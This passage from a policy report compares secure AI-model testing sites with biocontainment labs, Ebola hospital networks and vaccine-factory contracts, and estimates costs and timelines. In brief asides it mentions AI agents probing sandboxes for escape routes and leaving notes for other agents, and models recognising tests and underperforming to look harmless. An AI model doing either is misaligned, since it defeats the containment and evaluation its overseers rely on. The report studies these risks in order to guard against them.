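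Boston's delay came largely from neighbours who feared infection. An AI facility gives neighbours less reason for that fear, so its builders could reasonably hope to avoid most of this delay. Kansas is the more worrying precedent. If a company accredited its own secure rooms, as the SL5 standard allows, and an intelligence agency later refused to accept the accreditation, the finished site would be left waiting for approval, much as the Kansas laboratory is. The cheapest precaution is to get whoever will approve the site to agree to the tests it must pass before construction starts.

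### Running costs and sudden closures

A secure facility needs guards, maintenance and trained staff whether or not anyone is using it. In 2018, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, was paying more than $10 million a year towards running Boston's BSL-4 rooms, in addition to its research grants. In Kansas, operating the laboratory units cost $65.4 million between October 2023 and February 2026, or about $27 million a year, although none of the high-containment rooms was yet doing its intended work.

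Funding to build a high-containment laboratory is often easier to find than funding to run it. In 2013, when the European Union had eight recognised BSL-4 laboratories and more on the way, *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* called the long-term survival of the existing ones the most urgent issue.

Laboratory work can also stop at short notice. On 29 April 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services halted research at the Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, Maryland, after repeated safety violations. The facility, which had 168 staff, is one of the few places in the world where scientists can take medical scans of infected animals at BSL-4. *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations* (Schemmel, 2025) quotes a source who said the safety problems dated back to the previous administration.

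Eleven months later, the laboratory's status was still unclear. In a letter from Senator Van Hollen's office (2026), three members of Congress asked when the department had officially lifted the halt and when the facility would be fully operational. WFMD, a local radio station, described it as "largely inactive". NIH had meanwhile moved the facility to another division, and the letter cites reports that NIAID was giving biodefence a lower priority. The safety pause overlapped with this change of policy, which made it harder to tell why the laboratory remained inactive.

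Fort Detrick had an earlier closure in 2019, when the Army's own BSL-4 laboratory there suspended research on dangerous pathogens after the CDC found lapses in its procedures, as Williams reports in *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research*. An emergency plan that relies on one site, for viruses or for AI models, can lose all its capacity if that site fails an inspection.

### What COVID-19 did to capacity

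During the COVID-19 pandemic, American guidance allowed laboratories to run routine diagnostic tests for the new coronavirus at BSL-2 and required BSL-3 for growing the live virus, so the response did not depend on BSL-4 laboratories. This made thousands of ordinary laboratories usable at once, and no building programme could have added that capacity as quickly. Researchers working with live virus still had to compete for BSL-3 rooms, but it is hard to say how full those rooms were because there is no reliable register of them.

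New construction came much too late to help. King's College found that nine countries had announced 12 new BSL-4 laboratories since the pandemic began. Five of those countries had never had one. At the start of 2023, only three BSL-4 laboratories were under construction worldwide, including any planned before the pandemic.

Scientists also use this method to save space in normal times. Boston's researchers planned to grow Ebola virus in the BSL-4 rooms, inactivate it, and do most of their research on the harmless material at BSL-2. The method is safe only if the inactivation works. In 2014, CDC staff failed to inactivate anthrax bacteria properly, one of several lapses at the agency that year.

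AI evaluators could similarly run a model in a secure room and read the transcripts in an ordinary office, which would free the room for the next test. They would first have to check that the transcripts contained no weapon instructions or stolen passwords. Research on the weights themselves would have to stay in the secure room, because any working copy of them is worth stealing.

### Nobody knew how many laboratories America needed

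The United States had two BSL-4 laboratories before 1990 and gained three more in the 1990s. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, federal agencies and universities started or planned another ten within about six years, according to *Oversight Without Obstruction*. GAO's *Biological Research Laboratories* records that NIH justified the expansion by reporting a shortage of high-level containment laboratories.

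In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that nobody was in charge of the expansion of these laboratories as a whole. GAO later repeated to Congress that no federal agency had known how many the country had or what risk they posed together. Some agencies kept lists, but only of laboratories registered to handle certain pathogens. Even for BSL-4 laboratories, which were few, Garbuglia and colleagues found published American totals for 2007 and 2008 that ranged from five to 12, partly because some included unfinished laboratories.

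GAO recommended putting one body in charge of working out how many high-containment laboratories national goals required, where they should be and how much capacity already existed. That body could then keep the number "no greater or less than necessary", according to GAO's testimony. Britain already required a central body to approve or license each new high-containment laboratory, The Scientist noted. GAO also found no national standards for designing, building and commissioning them. Its recommendations were still unresolved four years later, when it repeated them in 2013.

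In August 2026 NIH proposed a new biosafety policy that would extend its oversight from genetic engineering to all biological hazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) concentrates on how institutions supervise their research rather than on how many laboratories the country should have.

NIH may well have been right about the shortage, but without a count of the existing rooms and an estimate of the work that needed them, neither NIH nor its critics could show whether there was one. Secure AI testing now has a similar problem, since no government has published how many secure places it has for such tests or expects to need.

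### Do more laboratories mean more accidents?

Filippa Lentzos, who started the Global BioLabs project with Gregory Koblentz, says that risk rises with the number of laboratories and of people working with dangerous pathogens (quoted in Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds*). As an invented example, if each laboratory independently had a 0.1 percent chance of a serious escape each year, the annual chance of at least one escape would be about 5 percent with 51 laboratories and 10 percent with 110.

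High-containment laboratories have not prevented every infection or escape. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. Mistakes in procedure accounted for 69 percent. In 2003, a researcher in Taiwan caught SARS in a BSL-4 laboratory, the highest containment level. Building faults can also cause escapes, as in 2007, when a damaged waste pipe at a British high-containment site released foot-and-mouth virus.

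An escape is more dangerous when the laboratory is close to many people, and about three quarters of BSL-4 laboratories are in or near towns, according to a count by King's College. When Ebola virus arrived in Boston, Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warned in ContagionLive that a worker accidentally pricked by a needle could quickly infect many others.

Laboratory staff can also be a danger. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which set off the building boom, came from a researcher at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the boom increased the risk of another insider attack, because it trained many more people to work with dangerous agents. In 2010 more than 10,600 people in the United States had approved access to the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

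American laboratories have a fairly good safety record. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, they filed 639 reports of possible releases with the CDC from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else. If the number of approved workers was roughly constant, that is about 1.5 infections a year per 10,000 approved workers. In Boston, consultants judged the chance of infection among the public to be "extremely low or beyond reasonably foreseeable". But the CDC reports cover only seven years, which is a short time in which to observe a rare catastrophe, and laboratories do not report every accident.

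The risk comes from the work done inside laboratories, so counting buildings cannot settle the dispute. A new laboratory adds risk if it leads scientists to do dangerous experiments that nobody would otherwise have done, but it may reduce risk if it takes over work from a less safe laboratory. *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases* uses the total floor area of each country's high-containment laboratories and a score for their management to estimate the country's potential for laboratory leaks. This may be a sensible way to compare countries, but the results cannot be evidence that more floor space means more risk, because the formula assumes it.

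How quickly laboratories expand also matters, because new laboratories hire new people. In experiments with fluorescent liquid, workers made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps, depending partly on their experience. In *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, Morse (2025) accepts that the spread of laboratories has raised the risks and argues for better training, standards and oversight.

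The reply is stronger for AI than for biology, because the developer has normally trained the dangerous model before a testing site receives it, and may be holding it on less secure computers. A more secure site can therefore lower the risk even if it adds to the number of sites. But each transfer creates another copy of the weights, and every site needs people who know how to bypass a model's safeguards. Lentzos's warning is therefore a reason to use a few well-run sites, or evaluators who travel to the developer, rather than many small sites with their own copies.

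### Where the comparison fails

A virus escapes from a laboratory when a seal leaks or a worker makes a mistake, and a filter that stops it today will also stop it tomorrow. An AI agent, by contrast, can search for a way out, trying one route after another and leaving notes for other agents, as OpenAI's models did before the Hugging Face incident. Most of a laboratory inspector's job is to confirm that every installed barrier works. A testbed for AI agents also needs people, or other models, to attack it on purpose and look for routes that its designers missed.

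AI barriers also become outdated faster. The walls of Boston's high-containment laboratory could contain Ebola as well in 2018 as in 2008, but nobody should trust a sandbox to contain a new model if legal disputes had kept it unused for ten years.

Theft also works differently, because a thief has to carry a pathogen out physically, keep it alive and grow more of it, but can copy model weights exactly over a network. Scientists can, however, rebuild some viruses from their genetic code. Morse recounts how researchers made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA and later reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. That work required skilled biologists and a suitable laboratory, and it is much harder than running a stolen model.

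Biology laboratories are also more strictly regulated than AI developers. Virologists answer to institutional, local and federal rules, as the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) points out in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, a satire about containment failures at AI developers. Such rules caused much of Boston's delay. An AI developer in the United States can build a testing site without a comparable licence, which is faster but gives outsiders less reason to believe that the site is safe.

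The most hopeful difference is that computers are easy to reassign. An engineer can wipe a rack of processors and give it a new task within days, but turning an office into a BSL-4 laboratory requires construction. The Kansas laboratory has needed years of repairs and tests since its builders finished, whereas AISI needed only weeks to resume most of its work. Boston and Kansas are therefore poor guides to how quickly a government could obtain processors or a sandbox, but they are more useful for estimating how long it would take to open a new building with shielded walls and vetted staff, especially if an outside body has to approve it.

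## How do emergency planners create surge capacity, and does it work for AI testing?

High-containment laboratories take years to open, so medical planners try to get more out of the buildings and people they already have. In a hospital, surge can mean treating many more patients than usual or adding a special ability, such as isolation, according to ASPR TRACIE's *Surge Concepts*, a US government guidebook. AI testing would mostly need the second kind of surge, because a site might receive only a few dangerous models a year, but each would need protection that ordinary computers lack.

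### Staff, supplies, space and systems

Planners usually divide surge capacity into staff, supplies, space and systems. *Beyond Resource Expansion*, a paper on hospitals in long crises, traces this division to Barbisch and Koenig. "Systems" is the vaguest of the four. *A Multisite Investigation of Areas for Improvement in COVID-19 Surge Capacity Management* notes that it can cover laws, financing rules, transport and agreements between organisations. In AI testing, it would include the legal authority to obtain a model and the developer's approval to copy the weights.

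This division helps planners identify which shortage will limit them. Kearns, Cairns and Cairns warn in *Surge Capacity and Capability* (2014) that beds and supplies are not enough if the staff lack the skills to treat the patients. According to the hospital guidebook, enough qualified staff can substantially make up for a lack of space. That is less true of AI testing, because even excellent evaluators cannot substitute for shielded walls.

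*Refining Surge Capacity* (Hick, Barbera and Kelen, 2009) added a scale from conventional to contingency to crisis capacity. The hospital examples below come from ASPR TRACIE and Kearns and colleagues, and the AI examples are inferences from them.

| Capacity | Meaning | In a hospital | In AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | The usual staff, space and supplies | Staff stay on after their shifts | The secure site runs tests day and night |
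| Contingency | Unusual arrangements, nearly the same care | A surgical recovery room serves as intensive care | Another guarded room gives equal protection |
| Crisis | The best care available, at significant risk to patients | Patients lie in classrooms or tents | Evaluators test behind weaker barriers |

Crisis capacity is harder to justify for AI testing than for hospitals. A patient in a tent gets worse care, but the alternative may be no care. Testing a dangerous model can usually wait, because its weights do nothing while they sit on a disconnected drive. Testing it behind weak barriers puts outsiders at risk, so evaluators should do so only if waiting would be more dangerous. That could be the case if criminals had already stolen the weights and defenders needed to know within days what attacks to expect.

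Hospitals also free up specialists' time by giving part of their work to other staff. After a mass shooting in Las Vegas, obstetricians opened and closed patients' abdomens while trauma surgeons repaired the injuries inside. Kearns and colleagues cite Israeli work on expanding a burn unit's nursing staff tenfold with quick training. AI evaluators could similarly try having software engineers start test runs and repair broken tasks, leaving the few weapons and cyber specialists to judge the results.

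### The Ebola network

Before the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the United States had four biocontainment units, hospital wards built for the most dangerous infections. *A Methodology for Determining Which Diseases Warrant Care* puts their total capacity at fewer than 20 beds. During the epidemic, the CDC designated 56 hospitals as Ebola treatment centres. American hospitals treated only 11 Ebola patients in 2014 and 2015, but a patient could need a large specialised team for weeks, as Herstein, Biddinger and colleagues (2016) explain in *Initial Costs of Ebola Treatment Centers in the United States*.

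According to NETEC's *National Special Pathogen System Overview*, the network now has four levels. Most hospitals are at Level 4, where staff identify and isolate a suspected patient and arrange transport. Level 3 hospitals can care for the patient for 12 to 36 hours. Level 2 hospitals and the 13 Level 1 centres can provide care for the whole illness, and the Level 1 centres also support the other hospitals in their regions.

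These tiers spare most hospitals from preparing for a task they cannot do well. In 2014, Brenna Doran worked at a 100-bed hospital in Los Angeles that spent months training to receive an Ebola patient. In *The US Built an Ebola Response Network*, Doran (2026) recalls that the first mock drill convinced the staff to isolate any Ebola patient and transfer them elsewhere.

Readiness began to decline within two years. *Sustainability of High-Level Isolation Capabilities among US Ebola Treatment Centers* (Herstein, Biddinger and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the 56 hospitals in early 2016. Three of the 33 that completed the survey had already given up their special units. Two said they did so because they needed the resources for more pressing work and another unit was nearby.

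*Update on Ebola Treatment Center Costs and Sustainability, United States, 2019* (Herstein, Le and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average centre had spent $1.76 million by 2019. Only about $225,000 of this went on upkeep over four or five years, but hospitals relied heavily on federal money that was due to run out in 2020. Of the 36 centres that reported they were still ready, 21 expected to remain so without the money, three did not, and 11 were unsure. More centres had probably been lost than the responses showed, because a third of the 56 hospitals didn't respond and the researchers knew that several of these had dropped out.

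Everyday use helped the remaining centres offset some of the cost of their special units. In 2019, 76 percent of the centres treated ordinary patients in these units when there was no emergency, up from 58 percent in 2016. But this made activation more disruptive. In the 2016 survey, hospitals with such units had to take an average of 6.3 ordinary beds out of use for one highly infectious patient. A second patient raised the average only to 7.0. Staff also couldn't train in rooms that patients were using. Ten of the 19 hospitals with convertible units would have preferred a dedicated one, although their cost estimates for a two-patient unit ranged from $1 million to $12 million.

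Federal money later returned. In 2022 the 13 regional centres received a total of $21 million (American Hospital Association, 2022). In September 2026 the health department's emergency agency, ASPR, expanded its Level 2 programme to 75 hospitals (ASPR, 2026), so the country is preparing dozens of hospitals for the same kind of patient for the second time in 12 years. Each hospital can receive up to $500,000 for building work, training and equipment (Stone, 2026).

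Even a working network may go unused. By 29 June 2026, an Ebola outbreak had caused 1,274 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 20 in Uganda. Doran writes that the only American to have tested positive by then went to Germany for treatment. South China Morning Post's *German hospital treats US Ebola patient infected in DR Congo* (2026) reports that another reached a Frankfurt hospital in July. US officials had offered infected citizens evacuation to "a designated safe location" in written guidance, without naming one.

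The government also started building a 50-bed quarantine unit in Kenya for Americans leaving the outbreak zone. Kenyans protested against it, as Daniel (2026) reported in *Why there's a debate over the new quarantine center for Americans*, and a legal challenge halted construction in June. Germany is closer to Congo than the United States is, so sending patients there doesn't prove the American centres were unready. But a plan for a dangerous AI model should name both the site that will receive it and the official who will send it there, because a government could otherwise pay for a secure site for years without settling whether to use it.

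### Sending samples up the line

The Laboratory Response Network uses tiers to handle samples instead of patients. The CDC, the FBI and the Association of Public Health Laboratories founded it in 1999, initially to identify germs that terrorists might use. It began with about 120 laboratories, according to *Biosurveillance*. *Enhancing Laboratory Response Network Capacity in South Korea* describes a lowest tier of about 5,000 "sentinel" laboratories, mostly in hospitals and clinics.

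When a sample might contain anthrax, staff at a sentinel laboratory check for common bacteria that look similar. They send anything still suspicious to a reference laboratory, typically run by a state or city, for confirmation. The reference laboratory follows a set sequence of tests and can pass the hardest cases to national laboratories, such as the CDC's. The most specialised laboratories therefore handle only a small share of all samples.

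The anthrax attacks of 2001 tested the arrangement. Idaho had one laboratory that accepted suspicious powders and objects. Officials from several agencies chose 50 reports to investigate on a conference call. State police escorted the samples to Boise, where the laboratory generally produced preliminary results within 24 hours, according to *Coordinated Response to Reports of Possible Anthrax Contamination, Idaho, 2001*. None of the samples contained anthrax.

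New York had a real attack and many more samples, which threatened to overwhelm the city's response laboratory. The CDC and the Defense Department helped expand it. Heller, Bunning and colleagues (2002), in *Laboratory Response to Anthrax Bioterrorism, New York City, 2001*, judge the effort largely successful, though many of them worked for the agencies involved.

Fear also produced useless work when a few anthrax cases led doctors across the country to request nasal swab tests, although no data supported using them on ordinary patients. Petti, Polage and Hillyard (2006) point out in *Screening Laboratory Requests* that planners had paid little attention to how sentinel laboratories should screen such requests. After a frightening AI incident, officials might likewise want every recent model tested at once.

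The network later helped with SARS and monkeypox in 2003, MERS in 2013, Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2016. This regular work probably kept its laboratories better practiced than an unused plan would have.

### Paying for a factory that was not ready

A factory costs money even when it makes nothing, so a government that wants one on standby may have to pay its owner a fee. In 2020 the US government did this with Emergent BioSolutions, which had a vaccine plant in Baltimore. Michigan Public (2021) puts the contract at $628 million. It included $27 million a month to keep the plant ready to make vaccines to federal standards, according to a staff memo from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The government could not save unused capacity for later.

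Emergent's plant was not ready. Before the company signed a separate $482 million contract to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, one of its executives had warned senior colleagues that its quality controls were insufficient, according to Maryland Matters' *Congressional Report*. In March 2021, it became public that the company had contaminated vaccine doses. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that poor quality control led to the destruction of about 240 million doses in late 2020 and early 2021.

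The government ended the contract in 2021, after paying Emergent $330 million, according to AP's *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker*. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) announced that another 135 million doses, made at the plant between August 2021 and February 2022, would be destroyed, bringing the total to 525 million. The investigators worked for Democratic committee chairs and were examining a Trump administration contract, but the executive's own warning supports their main finding.

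The failure was in how the government paid for readiness. It agreed to the monthly fee despite known flaws in the plant, and kept paying while Emergent destroyed doses. A better contract would have tied the fee to proof of readiness, such as a trial batch that passed inspection.

### Which methods carry over to AI?

The US government largely improvised its response to the newest cyber-capable models. IFP recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting.

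The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) contains a detailed plan for improving surge capacity, but mainly for people. The idea that the medical methods also apply to machines and buildings is an inference from the three cases and needs testing before a government relies on it.

| Method | Medical example | AI version | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiering | Sentinel laboratories | Quick tests first, the secure site only for worrying models | Inference |
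| Paid readiness | Emergent's monthly fee | A contract to clear part of a data centre | Inference |
| Conversion | Isolation units that treat ordinary patients | Isolated racks with everyday work | Inference |
| Reserved staff | Hospital staff on call | A register of cleared evaluators | Institute for Law & AI |
| Exercises | Mock Ebola drills | A timed drill with a real model | Joint training from the Institute for Law & AI; moving a model is an inference |

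Tiering could shorten the wait for a secure site. If quick tests cut the number of models that needed a single site from ten a year to six, the earlier waiting-time estimate implies that the mean wait would fall from 60 days to 15. But unlike bacteria, a model may recognise a quick test and underperform to look harmless. Evaluators should therefore refer some models to a higher tier even when their scores look reassuring. The quick tests also need a good sandbox, because an agent could cause harm before anyone refers it.

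### Clearing part of a data centre

Suppose a government paid a cloud company to guarantee it five server racks within 48 hours of a request. When the government requested them, the company would move its customers' work to other machines, wipe the racks, disconnect them from outside networks and let the government's guards in.

Emergent's example suggests paying most of the fee only after an unannounced trial. Government engineers could time the company, check that no connection remained and confirm that the racks could run a large model at the expected speed. The contract should also specify which customers' work the company must interrupt, because it might hesitate to interrupt its most profitable client.

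A cleared hall would still have other tenants nearby and technicians without government vetting. It would suit testbeds and models with published weights, but not a secret model that a hostile state badly wanted.

### Racks with an everyday job

A government could instead install racks in a guarded room and let vetted researchers use them until an emergency. As in the Ebola units, everyday use would cover part of the cost. It would also reveal broken chips and missing software before the racks were needed in an emergency.

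Converting a room for a test would probably take up more space than the test needs. One Ebola patient displaced about six others, and one dangerous model could displace every other project in the room, because none should share its network. A second model might then need little extra space, if its testbed was separate from the first. Planners should count how many tests a room can hold at once, which may be far fewer than its racks could otherwise support.

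Everyday users pose a risthat hospital patients do not, because one of them might leave behind malicious software that survives a wipe. Engineers would therefore have to check the low-level software on every machine before loading secret weights. Admitting only projects that already met the room's security rules would be simpler, even if this left the racks idle more often.

### A register of cleared evaluators

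The Institute for Law & AI proposes a national AI reserve corps of experts who already have security clearances, drawn from companies, universities and non-profit groups. They would train together, serve for short periods and get job protection like that of military reservists. The institute also suggests "zero-hour" contracts, which keep experts on a retainer so the government can call them in quickly.

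The preparation matters because American hiring is too slow to bring in new recruits during a 30-day test. The institute found that even expedited routes routinely take three to six months, and that a top-level clearance can take from six months to more than a year.

A register would not remove every obstacle. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens and cannot get a clearance. Others own shares or options in AI companies, which creates a conflict of interest when they work for the government. Employers may also refuse to release their experts in an emergency because they need them too. The government would therefore need to register more people than it has posts to fill, and it should know in advance which evaluators cannot test which developers' models.

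The list would also need frequent checks. In the 2019 survey of Ebola centres, 22 hospitals reported a new main contact since the previous survey about three years earlier. AI researchers also change jobs often, so a test call every few months would be an easy way to find out who could actually come.

### A timed drill

Kearns and colleagues warn that people may fail with a procedure they use only in disasters, and advise building emergency plans on daily routines. A testing site could follow this advice by using the same locks, forms and transfer methods for its ordinary evaluations. A full drill could then go as follows:

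1. The government calls the developer and the site without warning, and somebody starts a clock.
2. The developer's executives approve a copy of the weights, and engineers encrypt it and hand it to a guarded courier.
3. The site clears its racks, cuts their outside connections and admits evaluators from the register.
4. Engineers load the model and run a test whose correct score they already know. A low score would show that they had set the model up badly.
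5. Staff stop an agent on command, wipe the machines and account for every copy.

The first drill should use a model with published weights, so that a mistake can't leak anything secret. Later drills could use an older model with unpublished weights, which would also test the developer's approvals and software. Timing each step would show whether delays came from the courier, the engineers or an executive who couldn't be reached.

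A drill can also show that a site should refuse a model, as the staff in Los Angeles decided theirs should refuse Ebola patients. A small institute might learn from a drill, before any theft, that it could not guard a model's weights but could safely test an agent whose weights stayed elsewhere.

### What nobody can improvise

Within days, a government could rent racks, disconnect cables and borrow engineers to read transcripts. Shielded rooms and vetted staff have to be prepared long before an emergency. A shielded room must be built and then accredited, and approval of a finished building can take a long time, as it did for the BSL-4 laboratory in Kansas. Background checks on staff take months. The institute suggests using interim clearances more often and having agencies accept each other's clearances, but both measures work best for people an agency has already investigated.

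Chip features take longest to change. An emergency contract can supply more accelerators, but it can't add protection that the designers left out.

For these three needs, surge planning means building a small permanent core and using the faster methods to add capacity around it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes something like that core, an enlarged CAISI that would have its own high-security computers and give the president emergency assessments. The Ebola network has a similar structure, with 13 regional centres at the top and 75 other hospitals preparing to share the work.

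## What would enough capacity cost, how long would it take, and who should run it?

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the enlarged CAISI it proposes, with its own highly secure testing site, would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. IFP's estimate for CAISI's tasks does not include such a site. IFP also published *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo's plan for SL5 facilities that would eventually be far larger. Nevo worked on the RAND study that defined the five security levels.

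| Proposal | Purpose | Cost | Time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists, enlarged CAISI | Test models, warn the president, do research | $155–275 million, then $67–155 million a year | Construction starts in months 12–18; full capacity from month 18 | 128–512 chips are enough; national laboratories help at first |
| IFP, limited CAISI | Basic tests and standards | $26 million a year | An annual budget | $350,000 per technical employee |
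| IFP, equipped CAISI | All the tasks the government has given CAISI | Up to $84 million a year | An annual budget | Computing costs 8% of staff and overheads |
| Nevo, pilot sites | Run finished models; shelter a dangerous one in an emergency | No figure | Part of a sprint of two to three years | The government pays |
| Nevo, full SL5 sites | Use frontier models at full scale | Tens of billions of dollars | After the pilots succeed | The government owns them; companies help to run them |

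### What the figures leave out

The Federation's estimate covers one site. At ten models a year, a second site would almost end the queue, but it could nearly double the cost of construction. The plan also relies on the Energy Department's national laboratories for extra computing in less sensitive tests, and their budgets may have to cover some of that cost. The estimate dates from 2025, before AISI and OpenAI found out how much work it takes to make a test environment safe.

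How much testing a site can do depends heavily on how many chips it has. The sample evaluation of 10,000 long runs needed three 72-chip racks to finish within 30 days. A site with 128 chips would have fewer than two racks and would miss that deadline. A site with 512 chips would have seven racks and could run two such evaluations at once.

Staff would account for much of the running cost. The Federation wants 80 to 150 technical staff, who would cost $28 million to $53 million a year at IFP's rate. The Federation also suggests that Congress authorise the centre for five years. Setting up the centre and running it for five full years would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion, less than the $1.25 billion budget of the animal disease laboratory in Kansas.

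IFP's $84 million pays for staff, outside contractors and a modest amount of computing, but not a secure building. Adding it to the Federation's estimate would count evaluators' salaries twice. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in the 2027 fiscal year, which is close to IFP's limited version. Officials prepared that request before Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that alarmed the government in spring 2026.

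IFP suggests that the Commerce Department could also draw on a fund for one-off investments, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. At $50 million a year, the fund would need more than three years to cover even the Federation's lowest set-up cost, so Congress would probably have to pay for a building directly. The sum is small by national security standards. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does.

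Nevo's full-scale sites would cost on the order of a hundred times as much as the Federation's because they would have to support frontier AI at full scale. A government that only wants to test a finished model does not need a site like that. Nevo's pilot sites are more relevant because they would run models but not train them from scratch. Between emergencies, the pilot sites would do sensitive work for government clients, much as some hospitals treat ordinary patients in their Ebola units.

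### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's August 2026 design for a secure inference data centre would suit such a pilot site. This kind of data centre does little besides run models that have already finished training.

The design divides the facility into separate systems, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not gain access to the rest. Data passes between them through data diodes, devices that carry signals in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical cable and a sensor at the other, with no equipment for sending anything back. A question could enter through one diode and the answer leave through another, but an outside attacker would never get the two-way connection normally used to log in to a remote computer and look around.

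A diode controls the direction of data but not its content. An outgoing diode would carry stolen weights as readily as answers, so the facility also needs strict rules about what may cross. RAND wants engineers to use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the system follows these rules. Such proofs are practical only for fairly simple components, so RAND keeps features to a minimum and uses the same method from the first concept down to the circuits. Keeping the software unchanged also helps, because a later change could invalidate a proof.

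Steve Comer of RAND and William Young, a security consultant, presented a similar approach in March in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They began with the losses they wanted to prevent, drew a generic data centre and removed every step and feature it could do without. Their design has custom machines, no networking, very few people on site and a service that may be slow or intermittent. They think adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefits. If they are right, a government that hurriedly cleared part of a commercial data centre could get a useful testing site, but not an SL5 one.

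RAND says organisations can build its design today with proven technologies, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Two years earlier, it had concluded that nobody could achieve SL5. The new design's narrower task probably explains much of the difference, since a site that only runs finished models doesn't need most of the people, connections and changing software that a research company does. By "today", RAND means that nobody has to invent anything first. A site could still take a long time to open, because RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping.

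AI chips are less proven than diodes. IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, judges that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions. Shielding can reduce that risk but does not protect against tampering before delivery. The consulting firm Gladstone AI warns in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. A site built sooner would have to rely on inspecting foreign parts.

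### Could evaluators work in it?

RAND accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use. These limits would hardly matter for a test in which the model answers a long list of written questions, because evaluators could send the questions in one batch and collect the answers the next day.

An agent would be harder to test. If the testbed were outside and each exchange took a minute to cross the diodes, a 300-step run would include five hours of waiting. Putting the testbed inside would avoid the delay, but engineers would then have to prepare and approve its practice networks and tools before freezing the software. Evaluators who found a fault during a test could not just repair it.

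The developer would need to prepare as well. A new model may use methods of calculation that the site's software does not support, and an emergency is a bad time to verify a new program. The simplest precaution would be for each developer to check that its current model runs on a copy of the site's software, and to check again whenever it changes the design of its models. RAND's recommendation of emergency use therefore makes most sense if developers have already done these checks.

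### What if the dangerous model comes first?

Thiergart's goal for the SL5 Task Force implies that American developers could choose SL5 starting around May 2028. The table adds the time they would then need to switch. For the other plans, the table uses an assumed start date of January 2027.

| Plan | Its own timetable | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists' testing site | Full capacity from month 18 | July 2028 at the earliest |
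| SL5 Task Force's option for developers | Three to six months after the decision | August to November 2028, if preparations finish by May |
| Nevo's national sprint | Two to three years | January 2029 to January 2030 |

The Federation's date is the least convincing. Construction would begin between months 12 and 18, and full capacity is due in month 18, which leaves at most six months to build an SL5 facility. The laboratory in Kansas took seven years to build and then failed to satisfy its inspectors. A testing site would be much smaller and simpler, but six months to build, equip and approve it seems very optimistic. A builder who started now might also have to change the plans once NIST finishes the guidance that Guo and Tomlinson drafted.

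Forecasts suggest there is little time to build this capacity. The SL5 Task Force notes that many people expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within one to three years. The Federation cites warnings that transformative AI could arrive during the present administration, which ends in January 2029. Both made these statements before Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

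A model capable of dangerous cyberattacks has already arrived, before there is enough secure capacity to test and contain it. OpenAI confirmed in September that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, at least 22 months before any date in the table. Others will probably follow. At ten models a year, another 15 would need testing between January 2027 and July 2028.

The Federation says CAISI needs a secure enough site to hold model weights without an unacceptable risk of theft, and that being unable to hold them would severely limit its tests. Evaluators would have to work on the developer's premises or query the model remotely. A developer could also store the weights on a disconnected drive until a site was ready, but few companies would leave a valuable new model unused for 18 months while their competitors carried on.

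A model that is moved late may also have been stolen already. Nevo's pilot sites would take in models "discovered to be critical to secure after training", whose weights would have spent weeks or months on less secure computers. If a foreign state had already copied them, even a perfect SL5 site would protect only the remaining copies. An emergency site reduces the danger from a model that nobody has stolen yet, so it can't replace better security during training.

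The government could take some steps sooner. The Federation proposes using the first six months to arrange temporary access to classified computers at the Energy Department's laboratories and to agree with developers on how to obtain a model in an emergency. Nevo suggests a reserve of critical AI components, similar to the national oil reserve. Ordinary chips are not scarce for one evaluation, but having chips already inspected for tampering could save a new site weeks. The reserve's chips would need regular replacement, since old chips may run new models badly.

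Another reason not to wait for a crisis, according to IAPS, is that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and some features can't be added later at all. A government could follow this advice at low cost by reserving a shielded room in a data centre it is already planning.

### Who should own the site and run the tests?

One organisation could own the building, run the tests and decide what happens to the model, or different organisations could split these roles. For example, the government would own the full-scale sites Nevo proposes, and public-private partnerships would run them, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

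Developers could act fastest because they already have the model and the engineers who understand it, and they don't have to trust anyone else with the weights. But they earn money from releasing the model. Nevo argues that a company bears only a small part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, so it spends too little on security. The same reasoning applies to a test whose result could delay a product.

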